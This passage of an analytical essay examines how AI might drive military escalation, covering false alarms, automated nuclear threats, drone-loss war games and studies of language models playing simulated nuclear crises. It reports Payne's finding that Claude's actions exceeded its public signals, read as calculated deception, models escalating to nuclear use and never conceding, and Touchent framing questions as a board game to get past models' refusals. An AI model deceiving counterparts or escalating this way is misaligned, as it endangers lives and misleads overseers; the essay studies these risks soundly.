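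Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs interact all day, but opposing forces seldom come into contact, and most of their weapons cannot respond in fractions of a second. The crash shows that fast programs can drive a system out of control even when their owners thought they understood it, but it is no basis for estimating how often this would happen between armed forces.

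### What could slow an exchange down

Distance limits how quickly opposing forces can exchange attacks. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, however quickly a computer decided to launch it. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an exchange of missile salvos might take several hours and that even a lightning ground invasion would take days. Two sides can attack and respond within seconds only in cyberspace or when their forces are already close together, such as drones or ships in a narrow strait. Scharre expects people to lose control soonest in cyberspace, where Russian attacks have disabled Ukrainian systems within seconds.

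The second premise, that machines would misread one another, is plausible because the same movement can be interpreted in several ways. A drone that swerves to avoid a collision may look as if it is starting an attack run. People also misread such movements, but commanders can give them guidance that relies on their judgement, such as Scharre's example of an order to defend yourself but not start a war. A simple program cannot follow that order unless somebody turns it into exact rules. An agent built on a language model can at least accept the order as worded, though researchers are still using simulated crises to study how such models would act on it.

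The third premise is the weakest for the weapons now in service. Most automatic defences shoot down incoming missiles or shells. When a ship destroys a missile, the attacker loses the missile but has nothing new to retaliate against. For the exchange to grow, machines need authority to hit back, at whatever fired on them or at other targets. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced systems can already fire at the source of an attack. They also accept that their argument does not apply when only one side has autonomous weapons.

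Horowitz argues that the worst scenarios, in which people cannot stop an exchange, assume strange behaviour by armed forces, which want weapons that work and that they can control. Leaders also dislike giving up the choice of whether to escalate. In 2022 the United States declared that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover conventional drones, where commanders would feel the most pressure to let machines decide.

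If each side waits for the other to respond before firing again, a requirement for human approval on one side slows both. For example, if one navy takes three minutes to approve each shot, each exchange of fire takes at least three minutes. However, an enemy swarm that does not wait could destroy the navy's boats in that time. The navy's commander would then have a strong reason to remove the requirement, or to cut the approval time until the approving officer could only press a button.

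Advocates of autonomous weapons reply, as Altmann and Sauer report, that a drone could delay returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. A frightened sailor may mistake a flash of sunlight for an attack and shoot, which could start a war. A navy could reduce that risk by programming 100 cheap drone boats to hold their fire until they had lost two.

Holding fire works when the force can survive the first attack. If the enemy can destroy most of the boats at once, or if the boats are guarding a ship with 200 people aboard, the navy can protect its forces only by letting them fire early. Restraint, like crisis stability, depends on a side losing little by waiting.

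Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle whether AI makes nuclear crises more or less stable, and the same is true of flash wars. The argument that speed could turn an incident into a war is most convincing for cyberattacks and for armed machines at close range that are allowed to hit back. Elsewhere, a fast exchange seems more likely to leave leaders with a crisis than to become a war by itself. After 20 seconds of fighting in a strait, two governments might have a dozen dead sailors and conflicting records of who fired first. People would decide what happened next, but they would be angry and short of time, and much of their information would come from the machines that had just been fighting.

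### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He distrusted the system because it was new, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also checked with ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, but he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

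Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported an attack. They might have waited for more evidence. But tensions were high, and some of them feared that a large NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for a surprise attack.

Petrov had more reason to doubt the alarm than even odds suggest, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that one in every 10,000 checks by a warning system coincides with a real attack, and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks. Over 10,000 checks, it would give about 100 false alarms and, almost certainly, one true one. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms would therefore be real.

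Even that estimate is too favorable. With one check a day, it implies a real attack about every 27 years, but no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. If attacks are less frequent than that, true alarms would be even rarer.

Further evidence can quickly change the assessment if it comes from separate sensors whose errors are independent. The table assumes that every sensor is 99 per cent accurate.

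| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | About 1% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | About 50% |
| Alarms from three independent sensors | About 99% |
| An alarm from one sensor and nothing from another | 0.01% |

When the second sensor detects nothing, it cancels the first alarm, and the chance of an attack returns to one in 10,000. Petrov's call to the radar operators was a check of this kind, although radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Altmann and Sauer write that both superpowers received several false warnings, one of them from a training tape loaded by accident. People had time to check because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers hours. If an attack could arrive in two minutes, the second sensor might report too late.

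A crisis also makes the same alarm more believable. If one check in 100 coincided with an attack, leaders would be correct to take a single alarm more seriously than on a quiet day, but half of such alarms would still be false.

### What agents that combine sources might change

An AI agent could run the checks that Petrov made by phone, and many more, within seconds. It could check whether other satellites had detected the launch, whether anyone had announced a scientific rocket launch and whether a training program was running. Horowitz notes that recognizing a launch faster would give leaders more time to think. That would make the crisis calmer, as long as they used the time to deliberate instead of responding sooner.

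Scharre suggests that in such a crisis an AI system be given the single task of making the strongest case that the alarm is false. This is a sensible use of an agent because people can check each explanation it offers. The agent would argue just as hard against a true alarm, so its users would have to treat it as an advocate, not a judge. A country that could retaliate after an attack could risk being wrong for a few minutes, but one that feared losing all its missiles might refuse to install such an agent.

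An agent that gives a single probability of attack would be much more dangerous. Suppose it receives a satellite alarm, a report from a regional headquarters and a message from an ally, all based on the same satellite image. If it counts them as independent, it will report a 99 per cent chance of attack when the true figure is about 1 per cent. This mistake, which the agent in the hostage example made with one piece of blue cloth, could start a nuclear war.

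In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the movements of leaders and the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre says that KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports even when they had learned nothing, and that much of the data was bogus. An AI agent that read such reports might notice that they were repetitive or poorly sourced, or it might turn them into a fluent summary that made the threat look well established. SIPRI warns that an enemy can also corrupt the information in AI systems. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could do the same.

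Reliance on an agent could also remove the people most likely to doubt it. Horowitz worries that a military that fully trusted automated warning would employ fewer watch officers, or that automation bias would affect those who remained. He expects overconfidence to be most common early in a technology's life.

Testing cannot easily correct this overconfidence. Engineers can compare a self-driving car's decisions over millions of miles with what was really on the road. But they have no records of surprise nuclear attacks, so they would have to train and test a warning agent largely on simulations. Its peacetime record would show how often it raised false alarms, but not whether it could recognise an attack.

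## Threats, signals and the loss of uncrewed machines

A government that knows another state has attacked it still has to work out what the attacker meant. Machines make this harder because they may fire without an order. They also change the consequences of an attack, because an enemy can destroy an uncrewed machine without killing anyone.

### How states bargain in a crisis

Each side in a crisis tries to get its way without a war by convincing the other that it would rather fight than give in. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books from the 1960s shaped this field, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window should win, because only the other driver can still avoid the crash.

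Suppose a state blockades an island and warns a rival not to send a supply convoy. The rival values getting the convoy through at 10 points and avoiding a war at 200. It should send the convoy only if doing so raises the chance of war by less than 5 percentage points, since 5 per cent of 200 is 10. The blockading state does not want a war either, so the rival may estimate the added risk at 3 percentage points and send the convoy.

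To stop the convoy, the blockading state has to raise that figure above 5. Its president could promise in public to fire, which would make backing down humiliating. Its navy could also crowd the sea lane with warships, so that a collision or a nervous crew might start a war that neither government wanted. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

A threat works only if the other side can escape the punishment by complying. If the blockading navy seems likely to attack anyway, the rival gains little by keeping its convoy in port. Making retreat bearable also helps. In 1962 President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which made it easier for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to withdraw his from Cuba. A government needs control over its own forces to make its threats and its promises of restraint credible.

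### Whether anyone ordered the attack

People also act without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers on the island shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. The incident nearly triggered American strikes on Cuba's air defences (Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). Kennedy waited, although he did not know who had given the order. Khrushchev could then tell his officers not to fire again and expect them to understand. A leader whose AI agent had fired would first have to find out why it fired, and then whether a new instruction would prevent it from firing again.

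A government that says its machine attacked without orders gives a rival a reason not to retaliate, but a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. The claim is more believable if the attack brought no military advantage and similar machines have failed before. It is even more believable if the government then does something that would hinder a state planning further attacks, such as grounding every drone of that type for two weeks. Handing over the machine's logs would be stronger evidence, but it would also show the rival how the machine works.

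Blaming software is a more plausible excuse for some systems than for others. A state that has always said its officers approve every shot cannot easily blame software for one. The excuse is also weak when an agent only advises. According to a CNN report summarised in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". If American sailors had boarded the ship, an officer would have ordered it, and the chatbot's mistake would have been a weak defence to offer China.

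A government that blames a machine for an attack is admitting that it doesn't fully control its weapons. Even if the explanation is true, a frightened rival may decide to destroy those weapons before they fire again.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

Some strategists see a use for this loss of control. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by Horowitz in which Kennedy programs the ships blockading Cuba to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to pass. If Soviet leaders believed him, they would have had no reason to test his nerve, because the ships would have fired whatever he decided. But Kennedy would also have given up the chance to let a vessel through in an ambiguous case.

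The Soviet Union later built something similar for nuclear retaliation. Once activated, its Dead Hand system monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who would make the final decision.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether greater automation could help an aggressor. They asked Britons to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use strike aircraft or missiles there. Everyone first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

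In the first study, of 800 members of the public in 2023, people thought that if NATO crossed the line, a Russian launch was about 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat than under the threat that left the decision to Putin. Under the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent under the other threat. A second study, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

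The researchers also tested the milder version on 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, showing each of them both threats. The MPs put the chance of a launch at about 39 per cent for both threats. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat, a net change of about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a computer was involved, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

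Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect. In the first study, 35 per cent of people thought a launch more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Explicit threats also made people more willing to raise defence spending, so a state that made one could face a better-armed opponent later.

The public in the first study also thought automation made a mistaken launch, with no line crossed, about 13 points more likely, which raises a doubt about how automated threats work. In the blockade example, the rival compares the risk of sailing with the risk of staying in port. If automation raises both risks equally, it doesn't increase the safety gained by staying in port. People who became more willing to back down may have been reacting to a frightening system more than calculating what they would gain by complying.

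The experiments also skipped the hardest step for a real government, which is convincing others that the system is switched on. The researchers told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a state would be unlikely to share its source code as proof and would have a reason to bluff. They add that a rival need not be certain. If the system would add 10 points of risk to the convoy's voyage, a rival that thought it 60 per cent likely to exist should still add 6 points, which is enough to keep the convoy in port.

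Conventional forces could send similar signals. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a war game in which players gave their systems more or less autonomy to show resolve and commitment. But a boat authorised to fire by itself looks the same as one waiting for permission, so the owner would have to announce the setting and the rival would have to decide whether to believe it. RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that such signalling and escalation can happen, but not how often.

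### War games about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg examined the opposite situation, in which the machine is the target. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. In his scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior American commander. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

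All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and an army colonel on one of them said that "the gloves are off". None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed, and players joked about sending Katunia a bill. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and displays of force.

Only seven teams took part, but the three that recommended strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crewed aircraft. If those three would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, this split would have occurred by chance only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even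 when the pilot had survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

Some of the drone teams' plans could have made the next incident worse. One team threatened force if Katunia attacked again and wanted to send fighter jets to escort future drones, which would put pilots within range of the same missiles. The games stopped after the first response, so they do not show what Katunia would have done about the jets. All the teams also represented American military staff, who worry less about voters than a president does.

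Uncrewed machines may also be a poor way to protect an ally if nobody would go to war over their loss. Schelling argued that the few thousand American troops in West Berlin could deter a Soviet attack because their deaths would force the United States to respond. Deploying a squadron of drones does not commit a country in that way. RAND's players similarly found that crewed systems might deter better than uncrewed ones, although they did not think replacing crewed forces would necessarily look like a weaker commitment.

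### Crisis games with AI weapons that misfire

Jacquelyn Schneider runs crisis games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In an early series, some players had a cyber weapon that could disrupt an enemy's control of its nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with the weapon launched a nuclear attack. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider writes that players overestimated the weapon, although they were told its effects were uncertain. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most willing to use it. She fears that AI could cause similar overconfidence, but the series did not test that.

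A later game, which the Hoover Institution (2023) set in 2026, put an AI weapon at the centre of a confrontation between the United States and China. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, report the results for 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised an American president as Chinese militia boats crowded around a US carrier group near Taiwan. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained, and teams first recommended rules for using it. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Teams had to plan for a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

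China's attitude changed what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a standard test would miss a real difference of 50 versus 70 per cent about seven times in ten, so smaller effects could easily have been missed. Every team faced a misfire by an AI weapon, so the game cannot show whether either government would have reacted differently if a sailor had fired by mistake.

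Keating, a journalist, played the Chinese side in a round held in autumn 2025 and set in May 2026. The players, who included congressional staff and China specialists, advised President Xi on whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of a whole fleet. The system had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. Every group insisted that a person give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system then malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway.

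The players' caution would have made the shot awkward for China to explain. Washington would have heard that Chinese officers had to approve every shot but had not approved this one. Because the organisers scripted the malfunction, the round is evidence of how much control experts wanted to keep, but not of how effective that control would be.

Two other projects looked at whether players treat an opponent differently when it relies on AI, and their results conflict. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, experienced players took part in randomised crisis games in 2023, and the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, describe a game in which people playing China attacked when they faced an American council run by a language model but backed down against a human one. The randomised games are better evidence, because the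 second result comes from a single game. The two councils may also have behaved differently, so it is hard to say whether the players were reacting to the machine or to its decisions.

### Iran in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whose airspace it was in. President Trump offered Iran an excuse that day by suggesting that somebody "loose and stupid" might have shot it down by mistake, but Iran did not use the excuse. A senior commander called the shootdown a clear message, and another said that Iran had spared a crewed American patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people on board.

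Trump approved strikes on three sites and then called them off. He wrote the next day that he had stopped them ten minutes beforehand because he was told about 150 people would die, which he said was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation and Iran's claim about the patrol plane both support this, because a state can send a violent message without killing anyone only if it has an uncrewed machine to shoot at. But the restraint nearly failed, as the US government had an airstrike under way, a response that none of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams recommended. Trump's account also gives as much weight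 to the Iranians who would have died as to the absence of American deaths, so he might have gone ahead with a strike on an unoccupied target.

### Poland in 2025

On the night of 9 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot some of them down, and nobody died. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, while its ally Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. Trump said it could have been a mistake, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not.

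The number of drones made an accident harder to believe, because twenty separate navigation failures in one night would be extraordinary. But a single jammer could mislead twenty drones at once. Poland's government had to choose a response without proof either way. It called for consultations with its NATO allies, who sent more aircraft and air defences to the region but did not strike Russia.

Ten days later, three crewed Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace and stayed for about twelve minutes. NATO jets escorted them out without firing. The contrast fits the idea that states shoot at uncrewed intruders more readily, though the circumstances differed because the drones might have been carrying explosives towards a town. The Estonian incursion also shows that Russia was willing to send pilots across a NATO border.

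### Whether uncrewed losses calm a crisis

Lin-Greenberg argues that a government responds more calmly when it has lost only a machine, because it feels less anger and less need to weaken its enemy, and can more easily say nothing. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of one of its drones in October 2015, but when Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed rebels whom Turkey supported. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, when North Korea shot down an American spy plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not strike.

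Critics reply that a government may send a cheap drone where it would not risk a pilot, and that its rival may shoot at the drone because it expects no retaliation. Lin-Greenberg accepts much of this. In another of his war games, he found that expecting a mild response can make players more willing to shoot down a rival's drone. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports his view that leaders use drones more willingly in disputes.

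Both positions can be right, because one concerns how dangerous each incident is and the other how many incidents there are. Suppose two rivals have four clashes a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to airstrikes. The chance of at least one round of airstrikes in a year is about 19 per cent. If they switched to drones and the risk per clash fell to 1 per cent, but the number of clashes rose to 20, the chance would be about 18 per cent. There is fairly good evidence that each incident becomes less dangerous, but no comparable evidence on how many more incidents there would be.

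### From remotely piloted aircraft to agents

A remote pilot flew the Predator in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. A pilot who sees a foreign fighter approach can turn back or answer a radio warning. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. An agent that mistook a warning shot for the start of an attack could lose the chance to withdraw.

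Which side loses people also matters. Lin-Greenberg's drones were unarmed, and the government that showed restraint had lost none of its own people. If an agent directs armed boats and one of them kills twelve sailors, the other side has lost people even if the boat was uncrewed. The studies of lost drones don't examine how a government would respond to that. The Hoover game included such deaths but had no comparison case in which human error caused them.

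An agent may also be worth much more than a drone. Players called the Predator "mostly disposable", but destroying an uncrewed ship that carries the software coordinating a fleet's defences could leave the other ships exposed. Its owner would then have a strong military reason to strike back quickly, before the enemy used the advantage.

Researchers could test some of this with games that change one detail at a time in the same imagined incident. In three versions, a foreign boat kills twelve sailors, and each team is told that either the boat's captain, a remote operator or an AI agent chose to fire. In three more, the boat sinks an empty vessel and nobody dies. These six sets of games would show whether a government forgives a machine's decision more readily than a person's.

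## How language models behave in simulated crises

A headquarters would want to know what an agent's language model tends to recommend before letting the agent draft options in a crisis. Real crises provide almost no evidence, so researchers run simulations in which models run imaginary governments or advise real ones, and count how often the models escalate. The counts vary greatly with the rules of the simulation.

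### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Every day they sent each other messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The prompt did not mention a simulation and told the models that their actions had real consequences. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when a run began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

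No people played that game, so it could not show whether a human cabinet would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts who had played the Taiwan crisis game. Each model simulated whole teams of experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could have missed sizeable differences.

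All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not uniformly more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to use the new AI weapon, but only to find targets. The models were poor at imitating people. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated debates had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

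### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The best-known study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and a cautious leader. The other had the larger army and a leader whom the briefing described as unpredictable. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a threat to overthrow the government.

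On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Each side committed to its choice before seeing the other's. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them. Whichever side acted more forcefully gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

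According to Payne's detailed rules, a rival saw a signal only after both sides had acted, so signals could build a reputation but could not warn the rival before it acted. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. When it chose more dangerous actions, they went beyond its signals in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Payne interprets this as calculated deception, and some of Claude's written reasons support that interpretation. Another possible explanation is that a model does not always keep its decisions consistent with the statements it wrote before making them.

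Payne added accidents to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling their rivals that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

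### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Press accounts have confused Payne's figures, partly because he counts in two ways. The table shows how often each model reached a given level. Each model has 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts as two.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
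| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Strategic nuclear war by choice | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Counting by game gives higher figures, because a game counts if either side crosses the threshold. At least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games, and both did in 95 per cent. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gave about 75 per cent for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. The headline of King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave 95 per cent as the rate of signalling, though the text correctly reports signalling in every game.

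Even the correct figure for tactical use probably overstates how many games included a nuclear explosion. Payne appears to count every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and one of the higher-ranked actions is only a threat to destroy cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that tactical strikes and higher-ranked actions were also infrequent, making up no more than 11 per cent of any model's actions.

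Models reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told to expect an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one game it had chosen a final warning, one step below strategic war, and in the other a series of tactical strikes, three steps below, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both choices into attacks on cities. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but says clearly in the main text that it did not.

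The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only raise an action, never lower it, and that Payne included the results in each model's totals. The objection to the totals is right. Any accident from a final warning leads to strategic war, so a model that repeated the warning for five turns would have a 23 to 56 per cent chance of starting one without choosing to. Claude never chose anything above a strategic threat, which is evidence about how Claude behaves. But an accident of two steps from there would also have led to strategic war, so Claude's zero in the fourth row of the table is partly luck. The rule that accidents only escalate is more defensible as a way to study how rivals react to an accident, because unauthorised attacks do happen and are dangerous.

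None of this affects what may be Payne's most worrying result, that no model made a concession in roughly 650 decisions. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats and strikes also seldom made the other side more cautious. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear actions, which included signals.

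### The effect of deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a stated deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached the level of tactical use in only one of six appearances. With one, it won six of eight games and reached that level every time. Claude won more often without a stated deadline, winning all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

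In the race for minerals, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that testers should vary the time pressure as well as the story. That is good advice, but as he acknowledges in a footnote, the games cannot show that the deadline itself caused the change. The games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. One included a warning that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and another included the line "all options must be considered".

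Another explanation is that the game's rules reward escalation on the last turn, when nobody can retaliate and the more forceful side gains territory. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to this incentive. A real government still faces the consequences of its actions after a deadline passes. Running the same scenario with and without a time limit, and letting the game continue for a few turns after the limit, would help to separate these explanations.

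### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Twenty-one games are too few to measure how much a model's choices vary by chance. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced the back-and-forth of a game with many single questions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about how far to escalate in a crisis and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the decision-maker's country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

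In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's recommendations, and Claude never recommended it.

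The answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. Five identical answers is a strict test, though. A model with an 84 or 85 per cent chance of giving its usual answer each time would give it in all five runs only about 43 per cent of the time. Agreement was also harder to reach because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that makes answers fairly random. The instability is more serious on the 24 per cent of prompts where the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

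Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged over the eight models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

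The added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the strike was strategic, adding them increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models. Because the sentences always appeared together, the study cannot show which of the sentences mattered.

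A model's behaviour in a crisis is also a poor predictor of its other advice. Gemini chose "no escalation" in 58 per cent of answers, more often than any other model, but it rejected cooperation with arms control 69 per cent of the time.

Four of the seven authors work for the defence supplier Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in how governments judge these models, and the other three work for CSIS. The findings do little to promote the technology, though, and the team published its scenarios and the models' answers, so other researchers can check the work.

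### One model, four results

Both of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and so did a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last round of a contest with a state that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike always won the contest, and the target could not retaliate.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it reached nuclear use |
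|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | A nuclear rival and many turns to come | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | A nuclear rival and a risk of final defeat | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, in English | A rival that could not retaliate | 90 of 90 answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Many kinds of crisis, with no winner | Fewer than 2% of answers |

Payne's figures include threats ranked above tactical use, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Even so, it makes little sense to ask how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons without specifying the situation and the rules.

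### Objections to the simulations

The scoring in Payne's games supports the LessWrong post's complaint that aggression helped models win. Forceful actions gained territory. A threat to destroy cities earned no more than a milder nuclear threat until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted the stronger threat to earn more had a reason to use one first. Touchent's game went further by making a launch the best move every time. One defence of such rules is that real crises also reward the side that seems readier to fight, which was Schelling's point about the game of chicken. Models still made many nuclear threats in the benchmark, which had no points to win.

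Fixed menus are a weakness of all these studies. The benchmark offered one peaceful option and four forceful ones, two of them nuclear, so a model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time. Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of their menu by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control, usually to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Payne's menu included eight concessions, so a lack of options cannot explain why his models never made one.

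Models may also behave differently when a crisis is presented as a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike. Touchent's launch rates therefore come from models that had been told no real lives were involved, and some of the same models might refuse to advise on a real strike. Rivera and colleagues told their models that real lives were involved and still saw escalation, but those models were much older.

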